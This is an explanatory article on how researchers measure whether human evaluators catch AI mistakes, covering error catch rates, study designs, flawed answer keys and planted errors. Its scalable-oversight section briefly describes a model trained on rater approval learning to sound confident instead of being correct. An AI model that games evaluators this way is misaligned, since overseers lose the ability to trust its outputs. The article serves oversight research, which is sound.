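# Measuring whether human evaluators can tell when an AI is wrong

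## Why agreement does not show that errors are caught

Radiologists correct AI-generated reports, programmers review AI-written code, and AI companies pay raters to judge the answers their models learn from. An evaluator is anyone who judges an AI output or decides whether to follow AI advice. Evaluators are a useful safeguard only if they accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, case by case. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction run experiments to find out how well they do this. The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of all cases in which the evaluator accepts the AI's answer. It is a poor guide to whether evaluators catch errors because it counts accepting a wrong answer the same as accepting a right one.

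Suppose an AI gives 200 answers, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong according to the answer key, the reference answers researchers use to score both the AI and the evaluator. Evaluator A accepts every answer. Evaluator B accepts 144 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Evaluator C accepts 80% of the answers at random without reading them, which on average means 128 right ones and 32 wrong ones.

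| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted | 160 | 144 | 128 |
| Right answer, rejected | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 40 | 16 | 32 |
| Wrong answer, rejected | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 84% | 68% |
| Error catch rate | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 10% | 20% |

B and C have the same agreement rate, but only B can tell a wrong answer from a right one. B caught 24 of the 40 errors, and C caught eight by luck.

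The top four rows of the table cover every possible outcome of a verdict. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four categories for people who follow or override AI advice. Two rates can be calculated from these four outcomes. The error catch rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the evaluator rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of right AI answers that the evaluator rejects. Both are needed, because an evaluator who rejected all 200 answers would have a perfect error catch rate but would also have rejected 160 right answers.

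A little algebra shows why the agreement rate cannot stand in for these two. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the evaluator has error catch rate c and false rejection rate f, then

agreement rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)

correct verdicts = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Knowing only p and the agreement rate gives one equation with two unknowns, c and f. With p at 80% and agreement at 80%, the equation reduces to c = 1 − 4f. B and C both satisfy it, as do a flawless evaluator and one who rejects 40 right answers and accepts every wrong one. Across these cases, the share of correct verdicts runs from 60% to 100%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same calculation for an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time, and finds that final accuracy can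 lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. No other agreement rate allows a wider range of results than one that matches the AI's accuracy, although such a match may look like well-judged caution.

Rules of thumb based on acceptance rates have the same problem. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs that reliance on a system may be excessive, including an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy and a higher acceptance rate for incorrect suggestions than for correct ones. The first sign identifies A, who accepts 100% of the answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time. C shows neither sign because C accepts 80% of both correct and incorrect answers.

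The second formula also gives the condition for checking to improve accuracy. A's 80% is the AI-alone baseline, the accuracy an evaluator gets by accepting every AI answer without checking. An evaluator beats this baseline only if (1 − p)c is larger than pf. At p = 80%, the error catch rate must be more than four times the false rejection rate. B's is six times as high. C's two rates are equal, so C's checking makes the result less accurate than not checking. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the error catch rate must be more than 19 times the false rejection rate.

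### An experiment with the same pattern

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to say whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from an AI. Three car experts supplied the answer key, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The other groups also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical data, a written explanation, or both.

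The agreement rate rose from 64.9% with the barest display to 74.1% with the fullest, and the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The error catch rate went from 43.8% to 35.4%, but its variation across the four groups was within the range of chance (p = .218), so the cautious reading is that detection did not improve. A designer who looked only at agreement and correct decisions would still adopt the fuller display. The share of correct decisions rose because the false rejection rate fell from about 32% to about 23% and the AI was right three times out of four. All four groups still did worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every piece of advice. Over the whole experiment, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%.

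The researchers arranged the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when its photograph-based and data-based assessments agreed than when they conflicted. Agreement was still part of what influenced people. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the error catch rate from 37.5% to 25.0%.

Accuracy can rise in this way without any skill. If evaluator C went from accepting 80% of the answers at random to accepting 90%, the share of correct verdicts would rise from 68% to 74%, while the number of errors caught would fall from eight to four. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging a decision aid by accuracy alone. More agreement also does not always raise accuracy. In a pilot study with 121 people deciding on loan applications, Jakubik and colleagues found that showing the predicted financial outcome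 of each choice made people follow the AI more often, especially when it was wrong. They call these findings preliminary.

### Trust, reliance, detection and final accuracy

The vocabulary of this research comes from older work on autopilots, alarms and industrial control systems. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. They used "disuse" for the neglect of automation, which they attributed largely to false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treated both as failures of appropriate reliance, a term the field still uses. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

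Lee and See also distinguished between two concepts that later studies often blur: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust is an expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or submitting the AI's answer. Detection is a separate concept, the judgement that a particular output is wrong. Final accuracy is the share of final decisions that match the answer key, and it depends on the AI as well as on the person.

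People's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. Lee and See note that an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire cannot replace observing what people do.

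People's trust in a system is a poor substitute for testing whether they notice its errors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result was unexpected, and one condition of one experiment cannot establish that trusting people are better monitors, but it does show that nobody should infer poor detection from high trust.

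Whether evaluators rely on an answer also does not always match whether they detect an error in it. An evaluator with a deadline may accept an answer despite suspecting it is wrong, or reject a right answer out of general suspicion. Agreement may not even involve reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a person who accepts an answer may have reached the same one independently. Some experiments therefore record what people think before they see the advice, so that measures such as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) can count changes of mind.

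Lee and See distinguished the calibration of trust, meaning how well a person's trust matches what the system can do, from its temporal specificity, meaning how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's performance. Evaluator C accepts 80% of the output of an AI that is right 80% of the time, and so behaves like someone with perfectly calibrated trust. But C's trust has no temporal specificity, which is what matters for catching errors.

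Starting around 2020, many researchers turned from studying automation to studying AI advice. They borrowed a set-up from research on human advice, with an AI as the adviser. The AI makes a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. As a result, "appropriate reliance" usually came to have a narrower meaning, which is following AI advice when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rival definition that compares the person with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task.

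### What the studies measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, examined how experiments on AI advice measure these ideas. Their searches covered work from 2018 onwards and returned 729 results, of which they kept 22 studies.

| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance (following wrong advice) | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 10 |
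| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 9 |
| Agreement with the AI | 8 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 8 |
| Under-reliance (not following right advice) | 8 |

Raees and Papangelis observe that agreement and switching do not show whether reliance was appropriate, because both are measured without regard to whether the advice was correct. Accuracy does reflect whether the advice was correct, but it mixes the quality of the AI with the person's judgement. Twenty of the 22 studies also collected self-reports, such as ratings of confidence or trust.

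These counts make the field look better than it is, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even among the studies it included, at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. Both measures are needed because, as noted above, a person who rejects everything the AI says never over-relies. When a study reports both the final accuracy and the AI's accuracy, readers can calculate the missing figure themselves.

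In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, often crowd workers. The decisions were mostly choices among fixed options, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or which species a bird belonged to. Raees and Papangelis say that measures for generative AI, whose outputs often have no single right answer, remain largely unexplored.

### Why it matters for scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them on a task. Evaluators in that position cannot work out the answer themselves and compare it with the AI's. This makes agreement even harder to interpret, because a person who accepts a proof or a long piece of code may have checked it, or may have been unable to find anything to object to.

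Sometimes an evaluator decides whether an output is cleared for use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI systems, and note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. They distinguish error detection, in which a person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it, from handover, in which a person takes over once the system has failed or reached its limits. They also distinguish error detection from the more demanding goal of synergy, in which human and AI together do better than either alone. Clearing outputs depends on error detection. In the example of the 200 answers, B and C each clear 160, but 10% of the answers B clears are wrong, compared with 20% for C. The unchecked pile also had 20% wrong answers, so C has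 discarded 32 good answers without making the cleared ones any more reliable. B and C have the same agreement rate, so an organisation that monitored only agreement would judge them equally strict.

In other cases the verdicts train the AI. Suppose a developer rewards a model for each answer that the evaluator accepts. Under B, a right answer earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, so training favours right answers. Under C both earn it 80% of the time, and under A both always earn it. Rewards from A or C therefore carry no information about correctness, however many are collected. Training can favour right answers only if the evaluator accepts them more often than wrong ones. That difference in acceptance rates reflects the evaluator's discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than the criterion, which is how much evidence of error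 the evaluator requires before rejecting an answer.

Evaluators can do worse than accepting answers at random. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and a model trained on such verdicts would learn to sound confident. They also argue that errors become harder to detect as AI systems improve, because the outputs grow more convincing. The headline figures improve along with the AI, even if the evaluator makes no effort. If an AI were right 99% of the time, 99% of evaluator A's verdicts would be correct, with an error catch rate of zero.

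## What evaluators are asked to do, and in what order

To measure whether evaluators catch an AI's errors, researchers must first decide what the evaluators do before and after they see its answer. They can choose from three basic designs. In a two-stage design, each evaluator answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. In a separate-groups design, some evaluators work unassisted while others see the AI's answers to the same cases. In a verdict-only design, each evaluator sees a finished output and states how likely it is to be right.

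| Step | Two-stage | Separate groups | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person studies the case | Researchers randomly assign each person to work with or without the AI | The person sees the question and the AI's answer |
| 2 | The person answers alone | The person studies the case, together with the AI's answer if assigned to it | The person checks the answer, using any sources the study allows |
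| 3 | The person sees the AI's answer | The person gives one answer | The person states the probability that the AI's answer is right |
| 4 | The person answers again | Researchers compare the two groups on the same cases | Researchers compare the probabilities with the answer key |

### Answering before and after seeing the AI

Psychologists who study human advice call the two-stage design the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, made a binary prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and, to show they had read it, had to select the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they made their prediction again and rated their confidence in it.

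Comparing a person's first answer with their final one shows what the AI's advice changed. Suppose a person ends up right in eight of the ten cases where the AI was right. If they already had those eight right, the advice changed nothing. If they had only two right at first, the advice led to six corrections. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* to argue that studies of appropriate reliance need the first answer.

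On a yes-or-no question, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because those cases don't test whether the person can choose between conflicting answers. They use the other four to calculate RAIR, which is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right, and RSR, which is how often people keep their own answer when the AI is wrong.

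RSR excludes cases where the person and the AI agree, so it misses any error they share. If both accept a fake hotel review as genuine, RSR leaves out that case. The error catch rate includes it, so a two-stage study should report that rate as well. The two-stage design also cannot show whether someone switched because they found a flaw in their own reasoning or because they simply deferred to the AI.

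Some studies put a long gap between the two answers. In a 2022 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 lesions from video clips, first without the AI's diagnostic advice and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The gap makes doctors less likely to remember their first diagnosis and defend it. But doctors do not always give the same diagnosis twice, and some of that ordinary inconsistency will look like a response to the AI.

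### How answering first can change reliance

The main worry about the two-stage design is that it may change the behaviour it measures. At work, people often see the AI's answer from the start. Asking them to answer before they see it is a form of cognitive forcing, an intervention that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes people think. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs in hospitals are other examples. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) traces answering first to anchoring, the tendency of an initial piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. People who answer first form their initial judgement before the AI's answer can anchor it.

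Evaluators who answer before seeing the AI's answer may be anchored by their own answer instead of the AI's. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice more the further it was from their initial judgement, though it also cites one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strong initial disagreement. Answering first could therefore reduce reliance on correct as well as incorrect advice.

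*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary displays showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Each of the three forcing designs had a different requirement. People had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

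When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% with the cognitive forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same cases, so the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy considerably even with cognitive forcing.

Over all cases, however, accuracy was almost the same with the two kinds of display, at 56% and 57%. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%. The forcing designs seem to have made people somewhat less willing to use good suggestions too. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and pooled them in the main results, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of answering first.

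*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) isolated the effect of answering before consulting an AI. In the experiment, 130 people tried two well-known puzzles that tempt most readers into a wrong answer. Those who worked without help scored 33% on average. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start, by clicking on ready-made prompts, scored 49%, and those who could first answer alone scored 67%. The answer-first group also used twice as many prompts as the other ChatGPT group (52 against 26), although the groups were of similar size. Answering first apparently made people more willing to consult the AI. We don't know whether it would have helped them reject a wrong answer, because ChatGPT never gave them one. The first answer was also optional, so requiring one could have a different effect.

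Together, these experiments give good reason to think that a two-stage study does not measure ordinary reliance, but they don't show the size or direction of the distortion. A researcher can measure the distortion by randomly assigning some people to answer first and others to see the AI's answer immediately, as Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton did in a 2021 study of predictions about whether offenders would be rearrested. The matter is even less settled for AI-generated text, where answering first would mean writing one's own report or program before reading the AI's. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* describes the best design of cognitive forcing for such work as an open question.

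### Comparing people with and without the AI

Using separate groups avoids the problem because nobody has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. If researchers assign people at random and give both groups the same cases, the difference between the groups estimates how access to the AI affects accuracy and speed. Researchers can also calculate how often the assisted group catches the AI's errors and compare that with how often the unassisted group avoids the same mistakes.

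They cannot tell what the AI did to any particular person. Someone who accepts a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, needed a way round this when they compared data from two-stage studies with data from separate groups, as part of a test of combining independent human and AI judgements. For each case, they divided the actual shift towards the AI's answer by the shift that was possible:

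estimated acceptance = (agreement with the AI's answer in the assisted group − agreement in the unassisted group) ÷ (1 − agreement in the unassisted group)

Suppose an AI labels a fake hotel review as genuine. In the unassisted group, 40% of people also call it genuine, so 60% could have shifted towards the AI's answer. In the assisted group, 55% call it genuine. That is a shift of 15 percentage points out of a possible 60, so an estimated 25% of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with the AI accepted its answer. Repeating this for every case and averaging separately over right and wrong advice gives two acceptance rates. These can be compared with how often people in two-stage studies switch to the AI's answer when it contradicts their own.

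The estimate counts only the net shift. Suppose that a tenth of the people who would have called the review genuine on their own become suspicious when they see the AI's label. That lowers the share who call it genuine by four percentage points, so people making up 19 points must have switched to the AI's answer to produce a net rise of 15. The true acceptance rate among those who would have disagreed is then about 32%. The group averages are identical in both scenarios, so we can't tell from the data which one occurred.

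Small groups cause further problems. Berger and colleagues set acceptance to zero when everyone in the unassisted group already agreed with the AI, and also when the assisted group moved away from its answer. If the unassisted group is unanimous, no shift toward the AI's answer is possible, so scoring the case as zero treats missing information as rejection and lowers the average. Replacing negative values with zero raises it. For example, if the advice has no effect but chance produces estimates of +10% and −10% in two cases, the rule changes the −10% to zero, and the average becomes 5% instead of zero.

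In one of the datasets, from Lai and Tan's 2019 study of hotel reviews, only five unassisted people judged each review. If 80% of people would agree with the AI about a review, all five judges will agree with it about a third of the time. Averages over hundreds of reviews can still be useful, but the estimate for any single review is very rough.

### A realistic group comparison: default judgments

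When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment for the company claiming the money. Court staff must first check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build an assistant for this check. It recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied and quotes the passages in the case files that it based the recommendation on.

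The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes with material designed with one of the court's attorneys. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Both groups had the full case files and up to ten minutes per case to judge seven requirements. The analysis compares 204 case reviews from each group. The answer key was the majority view of three annotators who worked independently.

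Assisted reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unassisted reviewers and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Across the seven requirements, the accuracies that Worledge and colleagues report average about 88% for unassisted reviewers, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for assisted reviewers. Reviewers could therefore have achieved almost all of the improvement by accepting every recommendation. The remaining point over the AI alone is encouraging, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that it was statistically significant.

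The same accuracies imply that about 100 of the 1,428 recommendations were wrong. According to Worledge and colleagues, assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, so they followed fewer than 50. The reviewers made about 90 wrong decisions in total, so roughly 40 or more must have come from overriding correct recommendations. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these figures. Before the majority vote, annotators agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement.

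To identify over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues counted cases in which an assisted reviewer followed a wrong recommendation and an unassisted reviewer judged the same requirement correctly. They found a few such cases for each requirement, and more cases in which the assisted reviewer followed a correct recommendation and an unassisted reviewer was wrong. Because these were different people, they could have disagreed about a file for reasons unrelated to the AI, so the counts do not establish that the advice changed anyone's mind.

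Catching a defective claim is also easy to confuse with catching an AI mistake. Of 18 claims with inconsistencies, such as asking for more money than the original complaint allowed, unassisted reviewers rejected 11 and assisted reviewers rejected 17. That is a large practical gain, but reviewers could achieve it by following an AI that had flagged the defects correctly.

The benefit in a real court could be larger or smaller. The students had a checklist and more time than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case. They were also much stricter than the court had been. The court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough for rejection. Experienced staff might also use the assistant differently, especially after months of working with it.

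### Judging a finished output

In the verdict-only design, evaluators judge the AI's answer without giving their own. This suits tasks that are easier for people to check than to do, and it is often the only option when the evaluator could not have solved the task. Experiments on consultancy and debate use versions of this design, with AI systems arguing for answers before a human judge.

If the person gives the probability that each output is right, researchers can calculate the error catch rate and the false rejection rate at any cut-off. They can also measure discrimination and check whether answers rated 70% likely to be right are right about 70% of the time. They cannot calculate how much the AI helped, because they do not know how the person would have answered without it. They also cannot tell whether someone who rejects an answer could supply a better one.

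Asking people to judge an output probably makes them more alert to errors. A programmer who wants to finish a feature may never consider how likely the suggested code is to be right. A good result in a verdict-only study shows that people can detect the errors when asked to look for them, but they may detect fewer in ordinary work.

### Details that can change the result

In any study design, asking evaluators for a probability provides more information than asking for a choice. Suppose an evaluator gives every right answer a 90% chance of being right and every wrong answer a 60% chance. If asked only whether each answer is more likely right than wrong, this evaluator accepts them all and appears unable to detect errors, even though a cut-off of 75% would separate the answers perfectly. In a two-stage study, probabilities also show how much evaluators change their minds. If the study records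 only choices, a drop in confidence from 95% to 55% goes unnoticed, while a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a switch.

Researchers need to word the question carefully, because confidence in one's own decision is different from the probability that the AI is right. They should also ask for a choice, since a probability alone does not show what the person would do. Some researchers convert slider answers into choices afterwards, and then have to decide how to classify answers left in the middle. Berger and colleagues assigned such answers at random.

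Studies should record an evaluator's final action separately from the verdict because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, someone may notice an error without daring to contradict the AI. A study that records only the action would count this person as having missed the error. Better training in detection would not help someone who lacks the confidence or authority to object. As in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, general opinions of the AI should be recorded separately from both the verdict and the action.

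Evaluators can also respond in ways that fall between following advice and rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose a combination of fluid volume and blood-pressure drugs from a grid. The analysis distinguished treatments that the AI had mentioned, treatments within one grid step of those, and all others. The shift towards the mentioned treatments did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, which may indicate unwarranted reliance. However, choosing a neighbouring treatment helped preserve decision quality when the advice was poor, which a count of accepted and rejected advice would not have shown.

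Time limits matter partly because a study has to record unfinished work somehow. In the default judgments study, the website marked any requirement left unfinished when time ran out as satisfied. This may resemble what happens in a busy office, but it records an acceptance that nobody decided on. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by recording unfinished cases separately. They should also choose a time limit close to that of the real job, since a generous limit lets unassisted people do better than they would at work, and a tight one may push assisted people towards accepting whatever the AI suggests.

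Access to outside sources determines how evaluators can check an AI's work. The law students could open the original file and read the passage the assistant cited. Without the file, they could have judged only whether the explanation sounded plausible. Both groups in a comparison need the same sources, or the study will measure the effect of the sources along with that of the AI. In online studies, researchers also need to know whether people used an AI they were not supposed to have, or ignored the one provided. Hussein Keke and colleagues excluded 17 of 150 participants for inconsistent responses, such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT when they had used none of the prompts.

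Pay affects how carefully people check the AI's suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes and offered a $3 bonus to the top performer in each of three batches. The bonuses averaged about three cents per person across 260 recruits, a weak incentive to study every suggestion. The law students received a flat $100 gift card and dinner. Paying for each correct decision gives a stronger incentive, but if the AI is right 80% of the time, a person can earn 80% of the maximum by accepting every suggestion.

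Paying evaluators according to the probabilities they state can reward them for separating right answers from wrong ones. Under one rule, evaluators state the probability that an answer is right and lose the square of the difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Evaluators expect to lose least when they report what they believe, and they lose even less if they can spot errors.

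Finally, researchers have to decide what to tell people about the AI's accuracy. People who are told nothing have to guess how suspicious to be, and how much they rely on the AI will vary with their guesses. People who are told that the AI is right 80% of the time can report 80% confidence in every answer and look well calibrated without examining any of them. Feedback after each case also lets people learn the AI's accuracy as they go, and it may teach them to recognise its typical mistakes. It is usually best to give evaluators the information they would have in the real job. Any accuracy figure they receive should match the cases in the study, which may contain more errors than the AI normally makes.

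The choice of design follows from the question:

- **Does access to the AI make people more accurate or faster?** Use separate groups, and report the AI-alone baseline next to both.
- **When the AI contradicts people, do they change their minds at the right times?** Use the two-stage design, with a randomly chosen group that sees the AI's answer at once to check whether answering first alters the result.
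- **How often does the AI win people over when its answer is visible from the start?** Use separate groups and the acceptance estimate, with enough unassisted people on each case.
- **Can evaluators tell right outputs from wrong ones?** Use the verdict-only design and ask for probabilities.
- **Do evaluators act on their doubts?** Ask for a verdict and a final action, and record them separately.

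## Choosing the cases and how many are needed

Each of these designs needs cases in which researchers know whether the AI is right. The AI must be wrong often enough to measure the error catch rate, and its mistakes should resemble those that evaluators will see at work. Both conditions are hard to meet when the AI is rarely wrong.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Researchers count an AI answer as wrong when it differs from the answer key, but keys contain mistakes too. Suppose each question has two options, the AI is right 90% of the time, the key is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Then the AI is wrong and the key right in 9.5% of cases (0.10 × 0.95), and the AI is right and the key wrong in 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05). So 14% of the AI's answers are counted as wrong, but about a third of those are actually right. A perfect evaluator would accept these right answers and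 so would appear to catch only 68% of errors.

The distortion grows as the AI improves, because real errors become rarer while mistakes in the key do not. With the same 95% accurate key:

| AI accuracy | Answers that look wrong | Share of these that are key mistakes | Apparent catch rate of a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 17% | 83% |
| 90% | 14% | 32% | 68% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 50% | 50% |
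| 99% | 5.9% | 84% | 16% |

Mislabelling distorts the false rejection rate much less than the catch rate. With the 90% accurate AI, an evaluator who really catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of right answers would appear to catch 44% and reject 10.3%. Right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, so a few mislabelled cases hardly change the false rejection rate.

Researchers who know how accurate the key is can calculate the true rates from the apparent ones, but this simple correction assumes that the key's mistakes are independent of the AI's and the evaluators'. An AI may have learned from the same faulty textbook as the experts who wrote the key. If both make the same mistake, the AI's answer is marked right, and an evaluator who rejects it is counted as wrong. Evaluators may also share a misconception with the experts, in which case they reject a right answer and are credited with catching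 an error.

Even leading specialists make mistakes in answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. The researchers initially thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had failed several of them. When they went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50. A study that tested evaluators with the original key would have penalised them for accepting right answers. The corrected key leaves only one wrong answer from Astra, far too few to measure how often evaluators catch errors.

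Flawed questions and flawed grading do similar damage. Chandra and colleagues found that the wording of two of their problems left a convention open, so they accepted more than one answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit apparent AI errors on six physics benchmarks. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. On three of the benchmarks, the auditors attributed only four of 152 apparent errors to the AI. That share is so low partly because they examined questions that a strong model had apparently failed on every attempt, and such questions are especially likely to be faulty.

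A few mislabeled cases can distort a result. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. Each of 120 designs came in a correct and a faulty version, and a simulator checked which was which. On inspection, six of the "faulty" versions turned out to work correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These accounted for half of the errors the reviewers appeared to miss. Mahmud excluded them from the main analysis and reported results for the full set separately.

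Re-examining only the answers that look wrong introduces a new bias, because it can raise the AI's score but cannot reveal a wrong answer that matches a wrong answer key. It is fairer to give experts the disputed cases together with a random sample of undisputed ones, without telling them which answer came from the AI. Researchers can then estimate how often the key is wrong and repeat the analysis without the doubtful cases.

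### Natural and planted errors

Natural errors, which the AI made by itself, are the kind that evaluators will meet at work, but researchers have to find them first. Any error the experts miss is counted as a right answer, so a collection of natural errors leans towards those that experts can spot. A good AI may also make hardly any. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) planned to compare natural and planted errors in short financial briefs written by an AI, but 140 briefs contained no natural errors.

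Planted errors are ones that researchers put into outputs on purpose, so they know where the errors are and can choose how many to include. They can also show some evaluators an output with an error and others the same output without it, so evaluators gain nothing by rejecting anything that looks difficult. That strategy can work with an AI's natural errors, which may come mainly from hard questions, if the correct answers in the study come from easier ones.

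However, planted errors may be easier to catch. Mahmud compared natural and planted errors on 42 chip designs that had both. The natural errors were in AI-written code, and the planted ones were made by changing a single operation in correct code. The 12 AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural errors (5.6%) and nine of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected correct versions about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%), so they weren't just more suspicious in the planted condition. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out, while an AI's own error sits in code that the AI generated to look right.

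*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a wider gap for an automated checker of AI-written database queries. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. The checker withheld every answer with a planted error of the kinds covered by fixed rules and 70–90% of those with errors that needed an AI's judgement, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the query-writing AI had produced by itself. The gap is partly due to the planted errors coming from the same checklist as the checks, whereas natural errors can be of kinds that nobody thought to list. The checker had also withheld at least a third of the answers before errors were planted in them, so its high scores are not entirely due to the planted errors.

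*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience saw a mix of natural bugs and bugs that an AI had planted, and there was no evidence that they could reliably tell the two apart. This suggests that planted errors can look realistic, but they may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Difficulty also depends on the kind of error. Lijo planted wrong figures in the financial briefs and gave an AI reviewer a limited number of chances to consult the original company accounts. The reviewer corrected 89% of the errors in which the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief and so appeared there twice. It corrected between 44% and 67% of the other kinds, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The average catch rate in a study like this therefore depends on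 how many errors of each kind the researchers plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) raises the same concern about a set of 100 errors planted in research papers. The set has equal numbers from each category, although some categories may be much more common in real papers. All the AI systems tested on it struggled to notice when something necessary was missing.

All the direct comparisons of catch rates for natural and planted errors used automated reviewers, so they do not show how large the gap is for people. Researchers could find out by giving human evaluators natural and planted errors in the same cases, as Mahmud did with AI reviewers. Until then, a catch rate for planted errors is probably best read as an optimistic estimate. When enough natural errors are available, it makes sense to base the main result on them and report planted errors separately.

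Someone should also check each planted error, confirming that the output was right beforehand, that the change made it wrong and that the rest of the text fits the change. Evaluators can catch a wrong total without understanding the subject if the figures above it add up to something else. In the database study, the AI rewrote its answer from the results of the altered query, so the text and the data agreed.

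### How often the AI should be wrong

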